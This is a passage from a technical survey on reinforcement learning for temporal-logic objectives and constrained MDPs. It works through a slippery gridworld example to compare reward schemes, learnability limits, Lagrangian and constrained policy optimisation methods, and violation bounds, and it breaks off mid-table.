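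The first has four cells in a square. The agent starts in one corner, the two neighbouring corners are safe, and the opposite corner is forbidden. "Rest" keeps the agent where it is, and "go" takes it to one of the two neighbouring cells at random. The agent must eventually stay in one of the safe corners forever and never enter the forbidden one. It can always succeed by going once and then resting. But the automaton has one Rabin pair for each safe corner. An agent that trains with the first pair's reward gains nothing by resting in the second safe corner, so when it lands there it goes again and risks entering the forbidden cell. If both neighbouring cells are equally likely on each move, it ends up in the first safe corner with probability 2/3, and training with the other pair gives the same probability for the second. The right pair depends on where the first move takes the agent, so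 nobody can choose it in advance.

The second example has a single pair with an empty L, so the choice of pair isn't the problem. We can build a similar case on our grid by putting a second wall in the cell above G, which closes the long route, and changing the task to "always eventually (start or goal)". The agent can satisfy the formula with probability 1 by pacing between S and the cell above it, or with probability 0.81 by crossing the slippery floor to G.

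If the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in S or G, pacing earns an average of 0.5 per move, because only every second move ends in S. Crossing earns 0.81, because an agent that reaches G collects a reward on every later move. With discounting, the learner chooses to cross whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.235. Raising γ, which helped with the long route, doesn't help here, because the reward measures how often the automaton accepts, while the formula requires only that it accept infinitely often.

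### Rewards from Büchi automata

Hasanbeig and colleagues' logically-constrained reinforcement learning replaces the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, so the agent doesn't have to commit to a Rabin pair before it starts. If the automaton has several accepting sets, the agent earns a reward for entering a set it hasn't yet visited in the current round, and a new round begins once it has visited them all. On the patrol between S and the top right cell, an agent that paces next to S would earn nothing after its first return.

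The grid with the second wall has only one accepting set, so every visit to it completes a round. The agent is therefore again rewarded for each visit, and with an ordinary discount factor it crosses the slippery floor. According to Bozkurt and colleagues, the original 2018 version of the method might miss a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1.

Hahn and colleagues solve the problem by changing the product. Every accepting transition now leads to an extra final state with a small probability 1 − ζ and continues as before with probability ζ. The agent aims to reach the final state. In a simulator, this means tossing a biased coin at every accepting transition and, if it comes up heads, ending the run with a reward of 1.

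An agent that produces accepting transitions forever will eventually get heads, no matter how long it waits between them, so their frequency no longer matters in the long run. An agent that stops producing them may never get heads. On the grid with two walls, pacing reaches the final state with probability 1.

The probability of reaching the final state exceeds the satisfaction probability only because the agent can take accepting transitions before it settles down. The agent that crosses to G starts in S, which counts as accepting, so with ζ = 0.99 it reaches the final state with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.81 = 0.812 instead of 0.81. In general, the overestimate is at most 1 − ζ times the expected number of accepting transitions before the agent settles. Hahn and colleagues prove that above some threshold for ζ, a policy that maximises the probability of reaching the final state also maximises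 the satisfaction probability. The threshold depends on the expected number of these accepting transitions and on the gap between the best policy and the next best, and the learner knows neither.

Bozkurt and colleagues leave the product unchanged and use two discount factors. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts everything after it by γ_B. Any other state gives no reward and discounts what follows by γ. If every state on a run is accepting, the rewards add up to (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1. To keep this total close to 1 when accepting states are rare, discounting must be much weaker between them than at them. They therefore let both factors approach 1 so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) approaches 0. They prove that the expected return of each policy then approaches its probability of satisfying the formula, and that above some threshold for γ, the policy with the highest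 return also maximizes this probability.

The table compares these rewards on the grid with two walls.

| Measure | Pacing | Crossing to G | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | 1 | 0.81 | |
| Average reward, 1 per visit | 0.5 | 0.81 | crossing |
| Final state, ζ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.812 | pacing |
| One discount factor, γ = γ_B = 0.99 | 0.503 | 0.804 | crossing |
| Two discount factors, γ = 0.99999 and γ_B = 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.812 | pacing |

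The second discount factor doesn't remove the threshold from the original grid. For "(not lava) until goal", the agent passes through no accepting states before it reaches G, so γ is the only discount factor that affects the choice between the short and long routes. With γ = 0.99999, the learner takes the long route unless the slip probability is below about 0.00002.

### What happened in experiments

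Bozkurt and colleagues tested their method on a slippery grid with 20 cells. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slides to each side with probability 0.1. If it hits a wall or an obstacle, it stays put. It must eventually stay forever in a cell labelled a or one labelled b, and never enter a cell labelled c. The automaton has four states, so its product with the grid has 80.

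The robot used Q-learning for 100,000 episodes, with the discount factors from the last row of the table. Each episode began in a random state and ended after 100 steps. The robot chose all its actions at random at first, then gradually relied more on its estimates.

From one corner of this grid, the shortest route to a safe final cell carries a 0.2 probability of entering an unsafe cell. The robot learned a different route, which reaches a safe final cell with probability 1 and never enters an unsafe one. This is the same choice as the one between our short and long routes, and with γ so close to 1, the robot chose correctly. Its estimates were least accurate in two cells where every run ends with a return of either 1 or 0, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. These returns vary a lot from run to run, so their average takes a long time to settle.

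In a second experiment, the robot had to go back and forth between a charger and a baby, avoid a danger zone, and notify an adult only if the baby woke up. The automaton for this formula has 47 states, so its product with the same small grid has 940 states.

This method does not prevent the robot from entering unsafe cells while it learns, and the theorem covers only the policy the method converges to.

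Hahn and colleagues ran their method on 21 small models, the largest with 122 states before the product, and a model checker with full access to the models confirmed the probabilities the learner had computed. One model, called "deferred", shows how the choice of ζ matters. In it, the agent chooses once between two chains of states. The first is full of accepting transitions but leads to a place where there are no more, while the second has none but leads to a place where they recur forever.

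In theory, any ζ works here, because one policy has satisfaction probability 1 and the other can only come close to it. But if the first chain has 20 accepting transitions and ζ is 0.5, the agent misses the final state only about once in a million runs. When ζ was low, the 20,000 episodes of 80 steps in each experiment were too few for the learner to tell the chains apart, so it mixed them, which gave a satisfaction probability of 0.5. When ζ was high enough, the probability jumped to 1.

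A high ζ also has a drawback, because it makes rewards rare. At ζ = 0.9999, an episode of 80 steps ends with a reward less than 1 percent of the time, however well the agent behaves.

### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

The theorems of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt and colleagues assume a parameter above an unknown threshold and unlimited practice. With a PAC guarantee, the number of samples needed would be known in advance. Yang and colleagues used two tiny environments to prove that such a guarantee exists in an unknown environment only for finitary formulas. The truth of a finitary formula is settled within a fixed number of steps.

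In both worlds, the agent starts in a state g and has two actions. In the first world, action 1 leads to a good state h with probability p, and action 2 leads to a bad state q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. The second world is the same, but with the two actions swapped. The agent can never leave h or q, and its task is "eventually h".

If the agent knew which world it was in, it could repeat the right action until it reached h, and it would succeed with probability 1. An agent that keeps choosing the wrong action succeeds with probability 0. As long as every attempt leaves the agent in g, however, the two worlds produce exactly the same experience. After N samples, the probability that the agent has seen at least one revealing transition is at most

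1 − (1 − p)^N.

For p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 10,000, this is about 1 percent, and the agent has to guess in the other 99 percent of cases.

Hedging doesn't help either, because any policy's success probabilities in the two worlds add up to 1. No policy can therefore be less than 0.5 below the optimum in both, and an agent that always chooses at random succeeds with probability 0.5 in each. A learner that may fail with probability at most δ thus needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, that is about 1.6 million samples if p is 10⁻⁶ and 1.6 billion if p is 10⁻⁹. The bound grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every p.

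The same two worlds are also a counterexample for "always not q". For every other formula that isn't finitary, Yang and colleagues construct a similar pair of worlds. Every such formula has a sequence of labels that the agent can repeat any number of times without settling whether the formula is satisfied. Yang and colleagues attach these labels to the states where the agent waits, and choose the labels that follow so that reaching one side satisfies the formula and reaching the other violates it.

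The argument does not apply to a discounted reward, but for a rather unhelpful reason. If γ is 0.9 and reaching h earns a reward of 1, even the right action has a value of only about 0.000009 when p is 10⁻⁶. Every policy's value is then within a tiny tolerance of the best, so the learner meets its PAC guarantee whatever it does.

Finitary formulas are learnable because the designer can compute a number of steps, H, after which every run has either satisfied or violated the formula. The agent practises in runs of H steps and receives an undiscounted reward of 1 for each run that satisfies the formula. Known algorithms for runs of fixed length then give a PAC guarantee. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the main term in the number of samples is proportional to SAH³/ε², where S is the number of product states, A is the number of actions and ε is the tolerance.

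To see how existing methods behave, Yang and colleagues tested 15 algorithms, which combined five reward schemes with three learning rules. The schemes included those of Sadigh, Hahn and Bozkurt and their colleagues. The experiments varied p from 0.1 down to 0.001 in the two-action world and used up to 100,000 samples. Each algorithm learned well eventually, but the number of samples it needed to be within 0.1 of the optimum in 90 percent of trials grew steeply as p fell. Someone who doesn't know p can't tell how close the learner is to having enough samples.

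Alur and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, proving that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety properties. Their proof relies on a single safety formula that no algorithm can learn, so it leaves open whether others might be learnable. Yang and colleagues' theorem settles the question for each formula separately. The two papers also count samples differently. Alur and colleagues let the learner produce policies forever and count how many are not near-optimal. Yang and colleagues count the samples until the learner delivers a near-optimal policy, but they note that their proof can be adapted to the other count.

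This is consistent with the convergence theorems, because the thresholds that Bozkurt and colleagues set for γ and Hahn and colleagues set for ζ both depend on the transition probabilities. In the two-action world with p = 10⁻⁶, the right action succeeds with probability 1, but with γ = 0.99999 its return is only about 0.09.

### Knowing a little more about the environment

The impossibility proof relies on p being arbitrarily small, so it no longer applies if the designer knows a positive lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and others that uses such a bound to achieve a PAC guarantee.

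On the example grid, suppose the designer knows that every possible outcome of a move has probability at least 0.01. If the agent makes 300 moves to the right without slipping, it can be fairly sure that it can't slip at all, because a slip probability of 0.01 would produce such a run only 5 percent of the time. Without the bound, the slip probability might well be 0.005, which would produce the same run 22 percent of the time. The difference between a slip probability of 0 and 0.005 hardly matters over a short trip, but if the agent has to cross the floor forever, it determines whether the satisfaction probability is 1 or 0.

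Such a bound is plausible for a card game or a simulator whose designer wrote the random events, but it is harder to justify for a physical floor, because nobody has measured the rare events.

Other algorithms rely on a time instead of a probability. The guarantee for Fu and Topcu's 2014 method depends on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2024), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use the "ε-recurrence time", which measures how quickly a policy approaches its long-run satisfaction of the formula. The number of samples their algorithm needs is polynomial in this time and the other relevant parameters. In the two-action world, the right policy takes 1/p steps on average to reach h, so a limit on the time rules out very small values of p, much as a lower bound on the probability would. A time limit seems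 more natural to ask an engineer for, since they may know that a robot should finish each patrol round within an hour. But the limit is still a fact about the environment that the agent can't establish from a finite amount of practice.

A learner can also do without such knowledge and report how good its result is. Yang and colleagues describe a 2019 algorithm for formulas such as "eventually goal" that stops when its time runs out and returns a policy and a tolerance ε. The policy is within ε of the best, but ε may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

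### Bounded and discounted objectives

If the environment can't be restricted, the designer can weaken the formula. "Reach G within six moves without touching lava" is finitary, so a learner can give a PAC guarantee for it, and the best policy on our grid is the long route. But with a limit of five moves, the long route always fails, and the best policy is the short route, which succeeds with probability 0.81. As with the discount factor, choosing a good limit depends on facts about the grid that the learner was supposed to discover.

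GLTL, the logic from Littman and colleagues' 2017 paper, replaces the fixed limit with a random number of steps, after which each temporal operator expires. Suppose "eventually goal" has a 0.1 chance of expiring at each step. Each extra move then multiplies the probability of success by 0.9, as a discount factor of 0.9 would, so the agent again prefers the short route.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, identify uniform continuity as the property these learnable objectives share. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance, there is a number of steps after which nothing that happens can change a run's score by more than the tolerance. With γ = 0.9 and a single reward of 1, for example, two runs that agree for the first 44 steps have returns that differ by less than 0.01. "Eventually goal" is not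 uniformly continuous, because a run that hasn't reached G after a million steps can still reach it later and go from a score of 0 to a score of 1.

Every uniformly continuous objective has a PAC algorithm that works in all environments with finitely many states and actions. Yang and colleagues prove that this covers GLTL and also Bozkurt and colleagues' return, for any fixed choice of the two discount factors. A designer can therefore know in advance how many samples are needed to get close to the best return, but how close that return is to the best satisfaction probability remains unknown.

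Their third application is the reward machine, a reward function with memory. It is a deterministic automaton that reads the labels and outputs a reward on each transition. The automaton for the key task becomes a reward machine if we attach a reward of 1 to the transition from "key held" to "done" and 0 to all the others. Reward machines are more flexible than formulas because the designer can also reward intermediate steps, such as picking up the key. If the rewards are discounted, a reward machine is also PAC-learnable, but on the grid it has the same bias towards short routes as any other discounted reward.

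### Average reward

The average reward over an infinite run does not depend on how quickly the agent reaches G. An agent that arrives after six moves and then earns 1 per move forever has an average reward of 1, the same as if it had arrived after two. On the example grid, the expected average reward is therefore 1 for the long route and 0.81 for the short route, which are the routes' probabilities of satisfying the formula.

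In the grid with two walls, rewarding each accepting visit broke this match. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that for some tasks no reward based only on the current transition can restore it, even if the designer knows all the probabilities. The proof uses the car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A successful car drives to the station once, returns to its starting place and stays there forever, so its average reward equals the reward for staying there. A car that never leaves its starting place fails the task but has the same average reward, so any reward that makes the first car optimal makes the second optimal too.

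A reward machine can distinguish the two cars because its state records the visit. The paper shows that a designer can use reward machines to translate any LTL formula into an average reward, so that every policy with the highest average reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. The translation doesn't use the transition probabilities.

The patrol between S and the top right cell shows the main difficulty. The product has a large accepting end component, in which the agent can patrol forever. If the machine gave a reward of 1 for every move inside it, an agent that only paced next to S would earn the full average reward without completing a single round. The translation therefore selects smaller accepting components with just one permitted action in each state, such as the patrol's round trip of eight moves. An agent earns an average reward of 1 only if it eventually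 stays in such a loop, and following the loop satisfies the formula. The simplest version of the construction requires the designer to know which transitions are possible, but the general version does not.

The agent then has to learn a policy with the highest average reward, which is also hard. Earlier convergence proofs made assumptions about the Markov chains that policies produce. The translation generally produces environments with several places where a run can settle, like G and the lava on our grid, so the paper gives a proof without such assumptions. The algorithm approximately solves a sequence of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1. On the example grid, the factor eventually passes 0.949, after which the long route is the correct solution. A less slippery floor raises this threshold, but the factor still eventually passes it.

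The designer no longer has to guess a threshold, and the learned policies approach the optimum in every finite environment. But the agent can't detect when its discount factor has passed the threshold. Average reward itself isn't PAC-learnable, so the result holds only in the limit, as it must by the theorem of Yang and colleagues. If training stops after a million steps, the resulting policy has no guarantee.

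### Large state spaces

All the convergence results so far apply to a finite set of states, and the Q-learning experiments stored a table with a separate estimate for every action in every product state. This is practical for 940 states. A robot with a camera or continuous joint angles needs a neural network to estimate the values, and the proofs for tables don't apply to neural networks. A large automaton makes learning harder still, because the agent has to learn what to do in every combination of situation and automaton state. It also has to start learning again for each new formula.

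In *DeepLTL* (2025), Jackermeier and Abate train a single neural-network policy for many formulas. Their method uses the formula's Büchi automaton to find sequences of labels that lead to acceptance. For the original key task, in which the agent brings the key from the top right cell to S, such a sequence is "reach the key while avoiding lava, then reach S while avoiding lava". The policy takes the sequence and its observation of the environment as input. After training on many sequences, the agent can attempt formulas it has never practised, including ones for tasks that never end. In experiments with discrete and continuous environments, it satisfied formulas more often and in fewer steps than earlier methods of this kind. These results were measured only on the tested tasks, and there is no proof that the policy is close to optimal.

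## Constrained Markov decision processes

The learners in the previous section had a single aim, to satisfy a formula with the highest possible probability. For "(not lava) until goal", this aim favours the long route, however slow it is. A designer who also cares about speed may accept some risk of lava in return. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, keeps these two wishes apart. Each move brings a reward and also a cost, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget. If J_r(π) is the expected return of a policy π, J_c(π) its expected cost and d the budget, the problem is to

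maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own budget, but the example grid needs only one. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching G, discounted by 0.9 per move as before, and incurs an undiscounted cost of 1 for entering the lava. It can enter only once, so its expected cost equals its probability of ending in lava. A budget of 0.1 therefore expresses the risk limit from the first section.

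### Solving a known model

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can find the best policy with a linear program. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, describe this program for runs of a fixed length and credit it to a 1999 book by Altman. The program solves for the policy's occupancy measure rather than its action probabilities. The occupancy measure consists of the probabilities q_t(s, a) that the agent is in state s before move t and then takes action a.

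Working with q makes the problem linear. The agent faces the second slippery move only if it went right in S and didn't slip, so its chance of falling there involves a product of unknown action probabilities. In terms of q, that chance is 0.1 × q₂(between S and G, right).

The program maximises the sum of q_t(s, a) r_t(s, a) over all moves, states and actions, where r_t(s, a) is the expected reward of the move, including its discount. It has four conditions:

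- Σ q_t(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ 0.1, where c(s, a) is the probability that the move takes the agent into the lava.
- Σ_a q₁(S, a) = 1, because every run starts in S.
- Σ_a q_t(s, a) = Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) q_{t−1}(s′, a′) for every later move, because the agent can only be where its previous move took it.
- No q_t(s, a) is negative.

In state s on move t, the optimal policy takes action a with probability q_t(s, a) / Σ_b q_t(s, b), where b ranges over all actions.

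On the grid, six moves are enough for both routes. Let x be q₁(S, right), the probability that the agent sets out on the short route. The agent survives the first slippery move with probability 0.9, so q₂(between S and G, right) is 0.9x, and the total cost is 0.1x + 0.09x = 0.19x. The expected return, 0.656x + 0.531(1 − x), grows with x, so the best policy uses the whole budget of 0.1. It takes the short route with probability x = 0.1/0.19 = 0.526, and its expected return is 0.597.

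### Why the best policy tosses a coin

An agent that never randomises gains nothing from the budget. Slips are the only source of chance on the grid, so such an agent makes a fixed number of slippery moves unless it enters the lava first. Its probability of entering the lava is 0 with no slippery moves, 0.1 with one and already 0.19 with two. Making just one doesn't help, because the agent then has to turn back between S and G. Its best policy within the budget is the long route, with a return of 0.531.

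This happens in general because of the geometry of the linear program. Without the budget, the possible occupancy measures form a convex shape with flat sides, and every corner belongs to a policy that doesn't randomise. A linear objective always has an optimum at a corner. The budget cuts through the shape, creating new corners along the edges between old ones. On the grid, the new corner lies on the edge between the long route and the short route, 52.6 percent of the way along.

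*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, when rewards and costs are discounted and there are M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy that doesn't randomise. With one budget, the agent therefore needs to randomise between two actions in at most one state, which is S on the grid.

A budget also breaks the usual way of solving an MDP, which works backwards and picks the best action in each state separately. Suppose the agent starts in S only half the time and otherwise starts in the cell above G, from which it can reach G safely. It can then take the short route every time it starts in S, because its overall lava probability is half of 0.19, or 0.095. The right action in S therefore depends on runs that never visit S. Efroni and colleagues point out that the principle behind working backwards may not hold in a CMDP.

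### When an expected cost is a probability

The expected cost equals the probability of entering the lava because the agent incurs a cost of exactly 1, only once and without discounting. If the agent could climb out and fall in again, it would incur the cost twice, and the expected cost would exceed the probability. An automaton solves this problem because its "failed" state records the first violation, so the designer can assign the cost only when the automaton enters that state. This works for any safety formula.

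Discounting causes a more serious error. In the first section, a discount of 0.9 per move lowered the short route's cost to 0.163, below its risk of 0.19. A budget of 0.1 then lets the agent take the short route with probability 0.1/0.163 = 0.614, which raises the true probability of reaching lava to 0.117. The algorithm reports that the policy meets the budget, although it breaks the risk limit.

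The error is much larger when the danger is further away. A policy that is certain to fall into the lava on its 22nd move has a discounted cost of 0.9²², or 0.098, so it also meets the budget of 0.1. We can correct for this if we know the latest move on which the agent could fall. On the short route, that is the second move, so every fall has a discounted cost of at least 0.81. A budget of 0.081 therefore keeps the true risk of any mixture of the two routes within 0.1. This budget is somewhat too strict, since the best policy under it has a risk of only 0.094.

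Discounting the reward but not the cost also has a drawback. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the undiscounted probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, and note that an optimal policy without memory may then not exist. For example, a machine with two speeds earns 0.5 per step at low speed and never fails. At high speed, it earns 1 per step but breaks down permanently with probability 0.05 after each step. The discount factor is 0.9, and the probability that the machine ever breaks down may be at most 0.1.

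A policy without memory must treat every step the same way. If it chooses high speed with any positive probability, the machine is certain to break down eventually, so the constraint allows only permanent low speed, which has a return of 5. A policy that counts steps can run the machine at high speed for two steps and at low speed from then on, with a risk of 0.0975 and a return of 5.51. It uses high speed first because earlier rewards count for more, while a breakdown counts the same whenever it happens.

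Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013) study the case where reward and cost are both undiscounted in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*. They prove, under some technical conditions, that if the linear program has an optimal solution, a randomised policy without memory is optimal. The optimal policy on the example grid doesn't need memory either, even though only the reward is discounted, because it never returns to S.

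### Learning with a multiplier

The linear program requires a model, and it becomes impractically large when there are very many states. Most practical algorithms therefore turn the budget into a penalty and adjust the penalty during training. They work with the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price of each unit of cost. Once λ is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which it maximises the reward minus λ times the cost.

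On the grid, the Lagrangian is 0.656 − 0.09λ for the short route and 0.531 + 0.1λ for the long one. The two are equal when λ is about 0.656, which is also, by coincidence, the short route's return. For smaller λ, the learner always takes the short route and ends in lava with probability 0.19. For larger λ, it always takes the long route and never ends in lava. At the tie, both routes and all mixtures of them score 0.597, so the learner has no reason to prefer the mixture that just meets the budget. The agent therefore cannot learn the best policy from any fixed penalty, even if the designer finds the right value.

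The best achievable value of the Lagrangian falls as λ rises towards the tie at 0.656 and grows again beyond it. Its minimum, 0.597, equals the optimum of the constrained problem. This equality is strong duality, which holds for CMDPs in general. An algorithm can therefore look for a balance between a policy that maximises the Lagrangian and a multiplier that minimises it.

The simplest version, a dual algorithm, repeats three steps:

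1. Find the policy that maximises the reward minus λ times the cost.
2. Measure the expected cost J_c of this policy.
3. Replace λ with λ + η(J_c − d), or with 0 if the result is negative. The step size η sets how fast the price changes.

The Lagrange multiplier therefore rises after a policy that exceeds the budget and falls after one that stays below it. With η = 1 and a starting multiplier of 0, the updates on the grid example proceed as follows.

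| Round | λ | Best policy | Probability of lava | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | short route | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.63 | short route | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.72 | long route | 0 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.62 | short route | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 11 | 0.71 | long route | 0 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.61 | short route | 0.19 | 0.70 |

The learner takes the short route in the first eight rounds, then keeps switching between the two routes. The Lagrange multiplier rises by 0.09 after each short route and falls by 0.1 after each long one, so in the long run the learner takes the short route in 10 of every 19 rounds. This matches the optimal share of 0.526 and makes the average lava probability exactly 0.1. But no single policy in the sequence is optimal, since almost half carry no risk and the rest carry nearly twice the permitted risk. A smaller step size would keep the multiplier closer to 0.656, but the lava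 probability would still jump between 0.19 and 0.

A primal-dual algorithm replaces the first step with a small change to the current policy. In the version that Efroni and colleagues analyse, the agent multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's estimated value under the current Lagrange multiplier, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The share of short routes changes gradually but still overshoots. While the multiplier is below 0.656, the share keeps growing, even past 0.526. By the time the multiplier is high enough to reverse the growth, the policy is well over budget, and the share later overshoots in the other direction too.

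A designer can get the guaranteed average by storing all the policies and picking one at random for each run. But Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* that a robot's owner ultimately deploys a single policy. If training on the grid stopped after round 10, this policy would lead to burning in 19 percent of runs. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli also note in *SC2* that the guarantees of Lagrangian methods are asymptotic and need not hold during training.

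### Constrained policy optimisation

If the multiplier changes slowly, the agent can also learn a dangerous new skill before the penalty is large enough to discourage it. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) avoid this in *Constrained Policy Optimization* by calculating the multiplier from scratch at every update. Their algorithm, CPO, trains neural networks and aims to keep every intermediate policy close to satisfying the constraint.

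In each update, the agent runs its current policy and estimates how much each action would raise or lower the expected return and the expected cost. It then looks for a better policy that still meets the budget according to these estimates. The search covers only a "trust region" of policies similar to the current one, because the estimates come from states that the current policy visits. An agent that rarely goes right from S, for example, has little data on the cell between S and G. The size of the trust region, δ, is the largest average KL divergence allowed between the old and new policies. KL divergence measures how much their action probabilities differ.

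Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far an update can exceed the budget:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

Here J_c is a discounted cost with discount factor γ. The number ε is the largest difference, over all states, between the expected cost of choosing the next action with the new policy and the expected cost of choosing it with the old one, following the old policy afterwards in both cases.

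With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is 12.7ε. Suppose the agent on the grid currently takes the short route half the time and an update raises this share by five percentage points. Then ε is 0.05 × 0.163, or about 0.008, and the permitted excess is 0.104. Adding the budget of 0.1 gives a limit of 0.204, which is useless here because even the short route has a cost of only 0.163. The agent's estimate of the cost, however, would be exactly right, because the update changes only what happens in S, where every run begins. With γ = 0.99, the permitted excess would be 1,400ε.

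*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization (2026)* extends the method, but its bound also loosens as the discount factor approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks accordingly. It adds that neither analysis accounts for errors in estimating costs from sample runs. The bound for CPO also assumes that the agent solves the update exactly. In practice, Achiam and colleagues replace the return and the cost with linear approximations. They shorten the step if the sampled data show a violation, and they switch to an update that only lowers the cost if no nearby policy seems to meet the budget.

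They also describe a version of the update that would keep every policy within the budget if the first policy is within it and all estimates are exact. But this version would take very small steps when the discount factor is close to 1, so they gave up the guarantee to make faster progress.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Achiam and colleagues trained a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid in simulation. In one task, the robots earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. In the other, the point mass and the ant collected apples and had to avoid bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all the experiments, while a primal-dual learner often overshot or undershot it. On the circle task, the ant trained with the primal-dual method roughly met the limit for about 350 updates, but its cost jumped once it learned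 to run.

Starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 kept the point mass within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward. Fixed penalties did worse. With a penalty of 1, the ant earned a high reward but incurred an enormous constraint cost, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. On our grid, fixed penalties fail in the same two ways, one below 0.656 and the other above it.

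### Counting violations during learning

To compare algorithms by how they behave during training, theorists add up the excess cost over all K training episodes. An episode is one run of H moves, and the agent chooses a policy π_k before each one. The sum can take two forms:

- weak violation: Σ (J_c(π_k) − d)
- strong violation: Σ max(0, J_c(π_k) − d)

In the weak sum, a cautious episode can offset an unsafe one, while the strong sum counts only the amounts over the budget. Regret is the total shortfall in return compared with the best policy within the budget. It has the same two forms because an unsafe policy can achieve a higher return than the best safe one, which makes the shortfall negative.

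In 1,900 rounds of switching, the learner on the grid takes the short route 1,000 times, exceeding the budget by 0.09 each time, and the long route 900 times, staying 0.1 below the budget each time. Its strong violation is 90, but its weak violation is 0 because the rounds below the budget cancel out the rounds above it. Its weak regret is also 0, because the extra return from the short routes exactly offsets the return lost on the long ones.

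Efroni and colleagues proved bounds for both kinds of algorithm when the environment's probabilities, rewards and costs are unknown. Their strongest results are for an algorithm that solves a linear program before each episode. The agent calculates a range of plausible values for every unknown quantity and plans for the most favourable combination. On the grid, it therefore first assumes that the floor isn't slippery and takes the short route every time. As the agent falls, the lowest plausible slip probability rises. Once this reaches 8 percent, the agent calculates that it can take the short route with probability 0.651, which gives a true risk of 0.124. As the ranges narrow further, the risk falls towards 0.1.

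Ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm's strong regret and strong violation grow no faster than √(S N H⁴ K), where S is the number of states and N is the largest number of states to which a single action can lead. Their averages per episode therefore shrink at least as fast as 1/√K. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem of Yang and colleagues, because each episode ends after H moves, which makes "no lava during the episode" a finitary property.

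The bound is nonetheless very loose on a small example. With nine states, two outcomes and six moves, it is about 153√K if we set all the hidden constants to 1. Since no sensible policy on the grid exceeds the budget by more than 0.09, the bound is useless until about three million episodes have passed.

Efroni and colleagues could prove only weak bounds for the dual and primal-dual algorithms. They suspected that this limitation came from the methods rather than the proof, but left open whether stronger guarantees were possible.

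### Damping the swings

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) gave the first positive answer for a computationally efficient primal-dual algorithm in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. They add two terms to the Lagrangian, both scaled by a small number τ. One rewards the policy for its entropy, a measure of randomness that is highest when all actions are equally likely. This discourages sudden switches between the two routes. The other pulls the multiplier slightly towards 0 at every update. Together, the two terms give the problem a single solution, and the policy and the multiplier settle there instead of circling around it.

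Achieving this stability makes the solution slightly wrong. Suppose the agent on the grid only has to learn which way to go in S. With τ = 0.01, it learns to take the short route with probability 0.560, so its risk is 0.106. With τ = 0.001, the risk is 0.1007. A smaller τ brings the solution closer to the budget but slows convergence.

Müller and colleagues prove that if the agent can calculate each policy's value exactly, the policy's return and cost come within ε of their targets after a number of updates proportional to ε⁻¹⁰. This last-iterate guarantee applies to the current policy rather than an average over past ones. In an unknown environment, the strong regret and the strong violation both grow no faster than K^0.93.

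This means the agent can't keep violating the budget at the same rate forever, but the bound shrinks extremely slowly. The share of episodes that exceed the budget by at least ε is at most roughly K^(−0.07)/ε after K episodes. For ε = 0.1, even with all the constants set to 1, the bound stays above 100 percent until the agent has completed about 10¹⁴ episodes.

Müller and colleagues also tested the method on randomly generated environments with five states, five actions and five moves per episode. They made the reward conflict with the constraint, because the swings don't appear otherwise. The ordinary primal-dual learner kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran it. Changing its learning rate made the swings faster or slower but not smaller. The regularised learner's swings shrank over time, using settings they found by experiment. The theorem's settings would have taken too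 many episodes to show any benefit.

Later work has improved the rates considerably. In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) set the agent's target cost below the real limit by a safety margin that shrinks as the agent learns. On the grid, a margin of 0.05 would lower the best return from 0.597 to 0.564, and a margin of 0.01 would lower it to 0.590. The smaller margin would offset the excess risk of 0.006 that the pull on the multiplier causes at τ = 0.01.

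Zuo and colleagues choose a margin that shrinks no faster than the learning errors, so the total excess cost over all episodes stays constant up to logarithmic factors. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs (2026)* also loosens the budget slightly for designers who tolerate small violations and tightens it for those who don't.

The table shows how the bounds grow with the number of episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors.

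| Algorithm | Regret | Violation | Can episodes cancel out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear program | √K | √K | no |
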